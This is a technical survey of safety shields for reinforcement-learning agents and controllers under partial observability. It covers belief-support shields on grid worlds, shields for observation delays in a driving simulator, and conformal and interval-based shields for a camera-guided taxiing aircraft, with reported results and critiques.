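This procedure starts with a small region and grows it, and every intermediate region is enough for a valid shield. Stopping early saves time but restricts the agent more. The water tank algorithm instead started with all safe states and removed the losing ones, so its result was correct only once it had finished. For Avoid, the solver took 10 seconds to find a region of about 370,000 belief supports that included the starting position. After 167 seconds, the region contained about 10¹⁵.

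| Task and grid | States | Belief supports | Winning belief supports found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 s |
| Refuel, 6×6 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 s |
| Rocks, 4×4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s |
| Intercept, 7×7 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 s |
| Evade, 6×6 | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 142 s |
| Avoid, 6×6 | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s |

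The procedure can miss winning belief supports that need more memory than shortcuts provide, but Junges and colleagues report that it found the whole winning region on their test problems. They also tried a method that is guaranteed to find the whole region, which builds a compact description of every belief support. It finished on only three of twelve problems within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. On the small Rocks grid it took 400 seconds, compared with 19 for the first procedure.

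### Learning with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues gave these shields to agents trained with five deep reinforcement learning methods. Their main results are for REINFORCE, which updates a neural network after complete episodes. They trained REINFORCE agents for 5,000 episodes on each task, with and without a shield, and with and without the belief support as an input.

Shielded agents never broke a safety rule, as the theorems guarantee. Unshielded agents broke a rule in an average of 63% of training episodes across the six tasks. After training, they still broke one about 20% of the time.

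Shielded agents also usually learned faster. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random without a shield hit a trap after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not hit a trap, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. A shielded agent therefore often receives the reward for success early in training, when an unshielded agent mostly fails.

The state estimator alone helped less and did not make agents safe. It describes where the agent may be now, which is not enough to rule out actions that cause harm later. In the longer version of the paper, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trace one collision in Obstacle to this problem. The unshielded agent had several possible positions. Going south was a shortcut to the exit from most of them but led towards a trap from the others. The agent estimated the value of going south at 784, higher than for any other direction, and crashed two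 moves later. When it knew it was in one of the dangerous positions, it estimated the value of the same action at −456. The agent had weighed a likely gain against an unlikely crash, whereas a shield blocks an action if even one possible position makes it unsafe.

One unshielded agent received the shield's list of safe actions as an input, along with the observation and the belief support, but was free to ignore the list. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. The shield's benefit therefore comes mostly from enforcing the list, at least with this learning method and amount of training.

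Access to the belief support still helped agents that had a shield. In Obstacle, a shielded agent with this access learned quickly, while one without it needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn to connect its observations with its possible positions. When Carr and colleagues made the grids fully observable, REINFORCE soon found the best strategy for every task even without a shield, so most of the difficulty came from the hidden states.

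Shields made little difference to the rewards in Evade. About 90% of its belief supports are winning, and the agent usually had an equally good alternative to a blocked action. It could also scan the grid to find the other robot. Many blocked moves had only a tiny chance of causing a collision, so an unshielded agent that took them rarely collided.

In Refuel, a shield lowered the reward when episodes were short. The rover's moves have uncertain results, and with some luck it can reach its destination in under 13 steps without recharging. An unshielded agent took this risk and often succeeded. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge while it was still certain to reach a recharging point, and the episode ended before the rover reached its destination. The disadvantage disappeared with longer episodes.

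### Phasing the shield out

A designer may want to remove the shield after training, for example because it is too strict or because the network is easier to analyse alone. After the first 1,000 episodes, Carr and colleagues either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. With the gradual method, the agent could occasionally make an unsafe choice and receive the penalty for it, while the shield still prevented most other unsafe choices.

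| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks. The paper's caption labels them as violations per episode, but an episode can have at most one violation, so they must be totals for 5,000 episodes.

After the shield was suddenly switched off, almost half of the remaining training episodes ended in a violation. The agent had learned good routes but had never had to learn what to avoid. Even so, it ended up safer than an agent trained without a shield. In the snake game experiments of 2022, by contrast, policies that lost their shield became less safe than unshielded ones. The agents of Carr and colleagues had up to 4,000 further episodes to learn from their mistakes, which may explain the difference.

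Phasing out the shield worked far better, and rewards stayed close to those of an agent with a permanent shield. Five violations in 5,000 episodes may be acceptable if a bad state is only a nuisance, but safety is no longer guaranteed. The state estimator is harder to remove than the shield, because a network trained with the belief support as an input cannot run without that input.

### Too many belief supports

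All six grids are small, and larger ones can have far more belief supports. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* compared its own methods with a shield of the kind Carr and colleagues use. It could not compute that shield for Refuel because the number of reachable belief supports became too large. However, that test explored belief supports one after another instead of using the solver that handled a 6×6 Refuel grid in six seconds.

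Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. They extend each part with the outside states that the agent can reach from it in one move, and the part's model ends at those states. They compute a separate shield for each part, which tracks only the possible states within that part. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it.

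The combined shield provably never lets the agent enter a bad state, provided the parts together cover the whole model. The proof does not rule out stuck states, in which the shields leave the agent no action. For example, the robot with the biased beacon may be one step from the wall with possible altitudes 0.5 and 1.5, which belong to different parts. One part's shield allows only level flight, and the other's allows only a full climb or descent, so no action is left. A shield for the whole model would have kept the robot from reaching this belief support.

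For reach-avoid specifications, the agent's local goal in each part that does not contain the final goal is to cross into a neighbouring part from which it can continue. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe this procedure but do not prove that it always works.

| Task and grid | States in the whole model | Time for one shield | Time for a shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
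| Obstacle, 10×10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20×20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16×16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Evade, 8×8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16×16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

Among the models whose size the paper states, the largest that needed the new method has about five times as many states as the largest that the old method could handle. This is a smaller gain than the two orders of magnitude in environment size that the paper describes.

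On the smaller grids, agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with a shield divided into parts, 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After training, the success rate was 95% with either shield and 40% without one. The researchers chose all the divisions by hand, and they suggest that an algorithm could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them.

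*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) uses a similar division for agents that plan as they go. Before each move, the planner simulates thousands of possible futures and picks the action with the best average result. The example is a grid of four rooms with slippery floors, where the robot moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2.

The algorithm starts in the room that contains the goal and finds its winning region. The winning cells just inside that room become the goals of the neighbouring rooms. Whenever a room's winning region changes, the algorithm updates the neighbouring rooms, and it stops when no region changes. The regions it finds are always valid for the whole grid, but they can be too small.

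In one grid, the robot stands just inside a room, with a safe cell to its east and an obstacle one cell further on. Going east is unsafe because the robot might slide into the obstacle, and going south could also lead to a collision. However, the robot can step back west into the previous room and go east again, repeating this until it happens to slide past its original cell onto the safe one. The algorithm misses this plan because it analyses one room at a time, and the plan crosses between the rooms repeatedly. The original cell is winning only if the cells to its west are, and vice versa, so the algorithm has no starting point for either conclusion.

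Without a shield, the planner entered unsafe states in all nine test problems, averaging between 0.5 and 192 times per run depending on the problem, but it never entered them with any of the shields. A single shield for the whole model timed out after an hour on three of the problems, while the version based on separate rooms handled all nine, including one with 1.2 million states.

The results also depended on when the planner applied the shield. If it checked only the next move, its simulations still included unsafe later moves, and the rewards from those moves distorted its estimates. If it checked the simulated moves as well, it usually chose better routes. In the largest Refuel problem, checking the simulated moves too raised the average return from −248 to 934.

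The planner represents its belief by a sample of possible states. If the sample leaves out even one dangerous position, an unsafe action can look safe. Sheng and colleagues rely on a large sample to make this unlikely. A shield that tracked the full belief support would remove the risk, as long as the model of the robot and its sensors is right.

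## A car whose observations arrive late

In the grid worlds, the agent's information was incomplete but up to date. A self-driving car's sensors may report everything correctly, but the traffic moves while the data is being collected, processed and transmitted. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields for this case and tested them in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator.

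### An old state and a queue of actions

With a delay of d steps, the shield has received the state from d steps ago and the d actions the car has chosen since then. These actions are pending, meaning the shield has not yet observed their effects. It also has not observed what the environment has done in the meantime. Its belief support therefore contains every state the pending actions could have led to from the old state, and the next action has to be safe in all of them.

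This is a special case of the game over belief supports that solved the problem of the robot with the biased beacon. It is simpler because the old state and the queue of pending actions determine the belief support, so the shield does not have to store sets of states. Its strategy has the form

allowed(s, i, [a₁, …, a_d]),

where s is the last known state, i is the environment's input that arrived with it, and a₁ is the oldest pending action. The car has to choose its first d actions before any report arrives, so the strategy must cover this period too.

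Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, give a small game in which the controller needs the queue. It has three positions:

| Position | Safe actions | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 2 after a, 3 after b |
| 2 | a | 1 or 3, as the environment chooses |
| 3 | b | 1 or 2, as the environment chooses |

Suppose the controller sees each position one round late. If it last saw position 2, the play is now in 1 or 3, and b is safe in both. If it last saw position 3, the play is now in 1 or 2, and a is safe in both. If it last saw position 1, its next choice depends on the action it took there. If it chose a, the play is now in position 2 and it must choose a again, and if it chose b, the play is in position 3 and it must choose b again.

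### Braking on an old report

A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m to stop. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use half-second steps in CARLA, so the car travels 5 m during each step of delay if it keeps its speed. With a delay of three steps, it has to start braking when the latest observation shows an obstacle 40 m ahead.

The distance is different if the car has been braking or accelerating since the report:

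| Three pending actions | Speed now | Distance covered since the report | Distance needed to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 7 m/s | 12.75 m | 12.25 m | 25 m |
| Coast | 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m | 40 m |
| Accelerate | 13 m/s | 17.25 m | 42.25 m | 59.5 m |

If the report showed the obstacle 50 m ahead, a car that has coasted since then can still stop in time, but a car that has accelerated cannot.

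If the obstacle is a parked car at a known position, the delay does no harm. The shield can calculate the moving car's present position from the old report and the queue, so the car can still brake as late as 25 m from the obstacle. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's thesis extending the 2023 work, states more generally that a controller with enough memory can cope with any delay if the environment never has more than one possible move.

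The difficulty comes from movements that the shield cannot calculate. Suppose a report from 1.5 seconds ago showed another car travelling at 10 m/s. If that car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², it has since covered between 12.75 and 17.25 m, and its speed is now between 7 and 13 m/s. A pedestrian who can move 1 m per step may now be up to 3 m from the reported position. If an obstacle can appear without warning, the shielded car needs the full 5 m of extra distance for every step of delay.

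### Solving the game one delay at a time

Adding the queue to the game state gives an ordinary safety game, but its size grows exponentially with the delay. If the car has three actions and the delay is d steps, there are 3ᵈ possible queues. One of the CARLA models has about 1.1 million states, so with a delay of three steps the game would have about 31 million.

Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, developed a more practical algorithm, which the CARLA shields use. It solves the game without a delay, then with a delay of one step, and so on up to d. Treating the input i as part of the state s, we can write each solution in terms of the previous one:

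allowed_d(s, [a₁, …, a_d]) = ⋂ allowed_{d−1}(s′, [a₂, …, a_d]),

where the intersection covers every state s′ that a₁ can lead to from s. Once a₁ has taken effect, only d − 1 actions are pending, and the earlier solution gives the safe actions for that situation.

The intersection can be empty. In the game with three positions, suppose the delay is two rounds and the controller last saw position 2, with a and b pending. Action a moved the play to position 1 or 3. With b pending, the solution for a delay of one round allows only b if the play moved to 1, and only a if it moved to 3. No action is allowed in both cases, so this is a stuck state.

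The algorithm then removes earlier choices that could lead to a stuck state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In this example, it removes everything. The controller can win with a delay of one round but not with a delay of two.

The algorithm saves time because a state that is lost with a given delay is also lost with every longer delay. This is true because a controller that receives information early can always wait before using it. Suppose that in some state a car can avoid a pedestrian only if it knows exactly where she is now. That state is winning without a delay but lost with a delay of one step, so the algorithm discards it before considering longer delays.

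In the worst case, the computing time still grows exponentially with the delay. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, even a simple implementation was faster than leading general-purpose methods once the delay was more than trivial.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses a similar method for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Its shields have to remember past positions even when all observations are current, because the rules compare several positions. The algorithm first solves the game for the speed limit and discards the losing sequences of positions, then adds the limit on acceleration. On one vehicle model, it discarded about 90% of the sequences early, and the computing time fell from 48 to 19 seconds. On another, it discarded none and took slightly longer than the direct method.

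In some safety games, the controller can win no matter how long the delay is. Fränzle and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has this property is PSPACE-complete. They also proved that every safety game has a decisive delay, at most exponential in the game's size. If the controller can win with this delay, it can win with any longer one.

A controller may not have enough memory to store the whole queue. *Towards Responsible AI* extends the algorithm to controllers that remember only their last m actions. Such a controller has to allow for every choice of the d − m actions it has forgotten. It can therefore win only from states that are at least d − m + 1 steps from the nearest losing state.

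### Choosing a replacement action

When the driver chooses an unsafe action, a post-posed shield replaces it, and it may have several safe actions to choose from. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two ways of scoring states for this purpose:

- **Controllability** is the longest delay with which the controller can still win from the state, up to a fixed maximum.
- **Robustness** is the number of steps on the shortest path from the state to an unsafe one.

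Since the shield does not know the current state, it calculates the average score of the states that each safe action might lead to, and picks the action with the highest average. It weights all sequences of environment moves equally in this average. If some sequences are more likely than others, the shield may intervene more often than necessary, but the car remains safe because the shield chooses only among safe actions.

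The thesis gives an example in which the two scores lead to different choices. A robot moves on a grid with two forbidden cells, and the environment can push it one cell per turn. Observations arrive one step late. The robot was last observed just to the left of a forbidden cell, and the action "up" is pending. Only "up" and "left" are safe now. "Left" scores better on controllability, with an average of 2.85 against 2.81, and "up" scores better on robustness.

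In principle, the scores can differ by any amount. A car on a narrow mountain road may be one step from a fall and so have a low robustness score, but if nothing else on the road can move, it can drive safely with any delay. Conversely, a state can be many steps from danger and still be lost if the controller will have to respond to a choice by the environment before observing it.

Robustness takes much less computation than controllability. Computing it takes a single search through the states, while controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to the maximum.

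### The crossing and the pedestrians

In both CARLA scenarios, the shield supervised the simulator's standard autonomous driver, which the researchers had modified to drive more recklessly.

In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing with no traffic control. The model records each car's distance from the crossing, from 0 to 100 m in steps of 2 m, and its speed, from 0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. This gives 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations for each car and about 1.1 million for the two cars together. Each car can accelerate, brake or coast.

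A state counts as a collision if both cars are equally far from the crossing. Taken literally, this rule is too strict when both cars are 80 m away. It may also be too lenient close to the crossing, where cars at slightly different distances could still hit each other.

In the other scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk with pedestrians, who can move 1 m in any direction per step. The car must not exceed 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car is.

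| Delay | Time to compute the crossing shield | Time to compute the pedestrian shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

Each step of delay after the first multiplied the time by 3.5 to 3.8, so the time grew slightly faster than the number of queues, which triples with each step.

At the crossing, the shield without a delay braked continuously until the danger had passed. Shields with longer delays started braking earlier and intervened over a longer period, often switching on and off. They intervened to allow for the worst the other car could have done since the last report, and stopped when a new report showed that this had not happened. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds, and the cars never collided.

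With pedestrians, the shield also braked earlier as the delay increased, because a pedestrian could be closer than the last report showed. It occasionally reached a stuck state, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to discretisation errors. For example, a car at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in one step, but the model records only multiples of 2 m. Rounding can therefore put the car in a state that the model did not predict.

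The model is deliberately pessimistic, with stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulated cars had. A correct abstraction would instead have allowed for every possible rounding. The pessimism adds a safety margin, but a car that brakes harder than in the model can also end up in an unpredicted state. Slowing down is not always safer at a crossing, because the car may need to get across before the other one arrives.

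The car never broke the pedestrian rule, even after reaching a stuck state, but the proof does not cover stuck states. The thesis leaves the shield's behaviour in those states undefined and suggests using a finer model. A finer model could take a lot of computation if it also means shorter time steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a delay of 1.5 seconds would last 15 steps, and three actions would give more than 14 million possible queues.

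### What the delay costs the agent

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the effect on performance in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The child moves one cell per step, and the robot can move up to three, which helps it compensate for the delay. The thesis adds results for preemptive shields, which let the robot choose among the safe actions. The figures below are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps. The post-posed shield chooses replacement actions by robustness.

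| Delay | Treasures, preemptive | Treasures, post-posed | Interventions, preemptive | Interventions, post-posed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 43 | 117 | 91 |
| 1 step | 36 | 34 | 150 | 108 |
| 2 steps | 35 | 32 | 160 | 114 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 27 | 182 | 122 |

The first step of delay had the largest effect on the score. The robot collected more treasures with a preemptive shield than with a post-posed one but needed more interventions, probably because a post-posed shield moves it further from danger whenever it corrects an action. Choosing replacement actions by controllability or by robustness gave similar results.

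### Variable delays and late actions

Real delays vary from one message to the next. A shield designed for the longest possible delay also works for shorter ones, because it can hold each message until the full delay has passed. The guarantee fails if a message takes longer than the assumed maximum. Chen and colleagues extend their method to messages that arrive out of order and to a limited number of lost messages.

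Actions can also take effect late. If a car's brakes respond half a second after the command, the controller has to decide one step ahead, just as it does when its observations are one step old. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) studies this problem in timed games, where events can happen at any moment instead of at fixed steps. The controller schedules an action that takes effect after a delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggested timed games in 2023 as a way to extend their shields to continuous time.

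## An aircraft guided by a camera that can misread

Unlike the car, which got correct observations late, other systems get their observations on time, but some of them are wrong. Boeing developed a neural network called TaxiNet for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

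Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, reduced this task to a small model. It has five positions (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and three headings (left, straight and right), which makes 15 safe states. At each step the controller steers left, steers right or goes straight. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known states and counted how often it was right:

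| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet got only 62% of the positions right. It read an aircraft at the far left as centred (38%) more often than as far left (25%).

Such errors can directly cause an accident. When TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is centred and heading left, the controller steers right. If the aircraft is already heading right, this turn takes it past the 35-degree limit. A shield that relied on the same reading would allow the turn.

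### Why belief supports allow nothing

A shield based on belief supports would not make this mistake, because it allows for every state that fits the readings. But TaxiNet sometimes reads any of the five positions as centred and any of the three headings as straight. The model assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, so in the model the reading "centred and straight" can come from any of the 15 states.

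Suppose the shield does not know where the aircraft starts, and this is the first reading. The belief support then contains all 15 states, and every action is fatal in at least one of them:

- Steering left is fatal if the aircraft is already heading left.
- Steering right is fatal if it is already heading right.
- Going straight is fatal if it is at the far left and heading left, or at the far right and heading right.

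The shield has no action it can allow, although it could choose a safe action in each of the 15 states if it knew which one the aircraft was in. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal found no winning belief support for their version of the task. They point out that a state with a probability of 49% counts the same in a belief support as one with a probability of 0.01%.

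Filtering out suspicious images makes the aircraft safer, but TaxiNet can still report "centred and straight" in any state. Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany large errors. If such a pattern appears, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after several failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed this check, and TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images.

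### Predicting a set of states

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The standard version of the method needs calibration images whose true states are known and which the network did not see in training. Each image's score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true state, so a worse prediction gets a higher score. With 825 calibration images and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 785th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score, calculated the same way, would not exceed this threshold. The set tends to be larger for confusing images than for clear ones.

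The conformal shield allows an action only if a shield with perfect perception would allow it in every state of the predicted set C:

allowed(C) = ⋂ allowed(s), over all s in C.

Suppose every action has its intended effect. If the aircraft is known to be centred but could have any heading, the shield allows it only to go straight. If it could also be at the far left, even going straight is unsafe, so the shield allows no action.

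### How a small risk per step adds up

In the taxiing model of Scarbro and colleagues, wind and faulty actuators can change the effect of an action. The intended action happens with probability 0.9, and each of the other two with probability 0.05. An aircraft heading left has a 5% chance of turning too far even if the controller steers right, so no shield can rule out failure.

Their perfect-perception shield instead allows an action if its risk is at most a set limit. The risk is the probability of failing within a fixed number of steps if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. For the aircraft, they looked five steps ahead and tried limits of 10%, 20% and 30%.

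They proved that, with perfect perception, the probability of failing within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ,

provided that the shield allows some action at the start and never gets stuck. With x = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A limit of 1% per step is therefore compatible with a system that fails in most runs of 100 steps.

This bound cannot be improved in general. In a system with two actions, one completely safe and one that fails with probability x, the shield allows the risky action because the agent could choose the safe one at every later step. At the next step, the shield allows the risky action again for the same reason. An agent that always picks the risky action reaches the bound exactly, and looking further ahead does not change this. Unlike a limit on the total risk of a run, a limit per step ignores the risks the agent has already taken.

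Earlier shields of this kind compared each action with the safest one available, so they always allowed at least one action. Scarbro and colleagues use the same limit in every state, which makes their bound possible. But it also means the shield can get stuck even with perfect perception. For example, it may allow an action that leads to unavoidable danger just beyond the steps it examines. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to get stuck.

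### A local guarantee that depends on the calibration images

The bound does not apply to the aircraft, because its perception is imperfect. Scarbro and colleagues aim for a weaker, local guarantee for the conformal shield. With a probability of, say, 95%, an allowed action should have a risk of at most x, assuming perfect perception from the next step on. This guarantees little about a whole run. If the predicted set misses the true state 5% of the time, independently at each step, it has a 64% chance of missing at least once in 20 steps.

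Even the local guarantee is unproven for the shielded aircraft. Conformal prediction requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent images from the same distribution meet this condition. But the researchers collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random points on a taxiway. A shielded aircraft visits states that depend on what the shield allows, so its images may follow a different distribution.

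Suppose the predicted sets contain the true state for 98% of images near the centre line and 68% of images near the edges. If 90% of the calibration images come from near the centre, the overall rate is 95%, as required. If the shielded aircraft then spends half its time near the edges, the rate falls to 83%, even though the camera and the network have not changed.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating, and repeating. They have not yet shown that this leads to the desired guarantee.

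Other systems can recalibrate while they run. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, predict the regions where pedestrians will walk so that a robot can keep its distance. Their method resizes these regions based on how often recent predictions missed, aiming for a chosen average success rate over a long run. This requires the robot to observe where the pedestrians went. An aircraft that relies on TaxiNet never receives its true position, so it cannot detect which readings were wrong.

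### Intervals for the reading probabilities

Scarbro and Mangal estimate the errors separately for each state, so the estimates still apply when a shield changes the aircraft's route. Let Z(o | s) be the probability of reading o when the true state is s. A shield may change how often the aircraft is at the edge of the taxiway, but TaxiNet still misreads the state at the same rate when the aircraft is there.

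A finite set of images gives only an estimate of each probability, so each estimate is given a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a probability only if it would make the observed count too unlikely. For example, TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images. If the true probability of this error were 0.18%, there would still be a 2.5% chance of never seeing it. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0 to 0.18%.

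The safety guarantee needs all the intervals to be right at once. The taxiing model has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 readings, which makes 256 intervals. If each has at most a 0.05/256 chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. With this stricter standard, the interval for the error that never occurred extends up to 0.44%.

Every error is now possible, so a belief support consistent with these intervals would almost never exclude a state. The probabilities are still informative because many errors are rare.

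### The envelope of possible beliefs

If the reading probabilities were known exactly, the shield could track a single belief b. After action a and reading o, the probability of each state s′ would be proportional to

Z(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all s.

When the probabilities are known only as intervals, each admissible choice of Z gives a different belief, and the shield has to account for all of them. Scarbro and Mangal give an example of a system that has two states and never moves between them. The probability of state 1 is known to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The shield then receives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2.

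The reading favours state 1, but by how much depends on the true values. The lowest possible probability of state 1 combines the lowest starting value with the least favourable reading probabilities:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538.

The highest combines the most favourable values:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871.

The shield allows an action if, under every possible belief, the probability that a perfect-perception shield would allow it is at least β. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. The lowest probability of state 1 under any possible belief is 7/13, or about 0.538, so the shield allows the action when β = 0.5 and blocks it when β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a probability of 0.727 and allow the action in both cases.

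Calculating the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes impractical. An extreme belief can combine with either end of the reading interval for each state, so with 16 states it can lead to as many as 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations in a single step. Each of these can branch again at the next step. The exact set can also become non-convex, which makes it hard to describe with a few inequalities.

The practical solution is to keep an envelope, a simpler set that contains all the possible beliefs and perhaps some impossible ones. Scarbro and Mangal store only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. They calculate the new bounds with linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints that computers can solve quickly. Each update has four steps:

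1. Apply the known dynamics of the aircraft to the old envelope. This step is already linear.
2. Multiply the probability y of each state by the probability w of the reading in that state. Both are uncertain, so their product is not linear. The method replaces it with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick relaxation, that allow the true product and some values close to it.
3. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. A change of variables, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, turns this division into linear constraints as well.
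4. Find the lowest and highest possible probability of each state.

Suppose y is between 0.4 and 0.6 and w is between 0.7 and 0.9. For y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the true product is 0.40, and the relaxation allows anything from 0.39 to 0.41. The relaxation is exact at the ends of the intervals, so it introduces no error in the two-state example.

In larger models, these approximations build up. Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with a large sample of beliefs known to be possible. On the taxiing task, the envelope's worst-case probability that an action was safe was on average about 0.05 lower than the sample's. With β = 0.9, a shield might therefore block an action whose true worst-case probability is 0.94.

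### The guarantee for a whole run

Suppose that the aircraft starts in a safe state, that the model of its movements is exact, and that the controller takes only allowed actions. Let γ be the lowest probability of staying safe for one more step after an action that the perfect-perception shield allows. Scarbro and Mangal proved that, if all the intervals are correct, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

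(βγ)ᴴ.

The theorem therefore involves two probabilities. The first is the confidence, for example 95%, that the calibration data gave correct intervals. The second is the probability that a run stays safe if those intervals are correct. Unlike the bound for perfect perception, the theorem covers a whole run with misreadings.

The bound shrinks quickly, as the bound on per-step risk did. In the test models γ is 1, so with β = 0.95 the guaranteed probability of surviving 20 steps is 36%. A 99% guarantee would require β = 0.9995, and the shield would then rarely allow any action. In tests with β = 0.95, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% to 73% of runs, so the bound was far from tight.

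### Failing or getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four tasks. They used the real TaxiNet error rates for the aircraft and a network of their own for CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole. Obstacle and Refuel are versions of the grid worlds described earlier, with artificial reading errors. In Obstacle, the agent has only three different readings for 50 states. In Refuel, the readings no longer show whether the rover has crashed or has any fuel left.

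They compared five shields:

- The **current-reading** shield ignores the history.
- The **belief-support** shield is the one from the grid worlds.
- The **single-belief** shield treats the estimated reading probabilities as exact.
- The **sampled-belief** shield tracks 500 possible beliefs, which may miss the worst one.
- The **envelope** shield is the only one of the five to which the new theorem applies.

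In these runs, a neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions, and the shield replaced a blocked action with a random allowed one. The reading probabilities were random values within their intervals. The table shows the percentages of runs that failed and that got stuck, out of 200 runs for each entry. The rest succeeded. For each shield with a threshold β, the table uses the value of β that gave the fewest failures.

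| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck | Obstacle: failed / stuck | CartPole: failed / stuck | Refuel: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Too many supports |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Too slow | Too slow |

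9% of the TaxiNet runs failed with the belief-support shield. This seems odd, because the shield had no winning belief support and blocked nearly everything from the first step. Perhaps some runs started in the failure state.

In CartPole, a single reading nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield matters little. In the other tasks, shields that failed less often generally got stuck more often. On TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck slightly more often. The envelope shield still failed in a quarter of the runs, because a shield cannot recover information that the camera never provided.

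The envelope's advantage is also uncertain. With 200 runs, its true failure rate on TaxiNet could be from 20% to 32%, and the single-belief shield's could be from 29% to 43%. In a separate test, Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the confidence intervals and chose the reading probabilities to cause many failures. In the best results, the envelope failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%.

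Simpler shields often complete more runs. With a lower threshold, the single-belief shield completed 63% of the TaxiNet runs, compared with 53% for the envelope. In Refuel, the current-reading shield completed 97% and never got stuck, but 3% of its runs failed.

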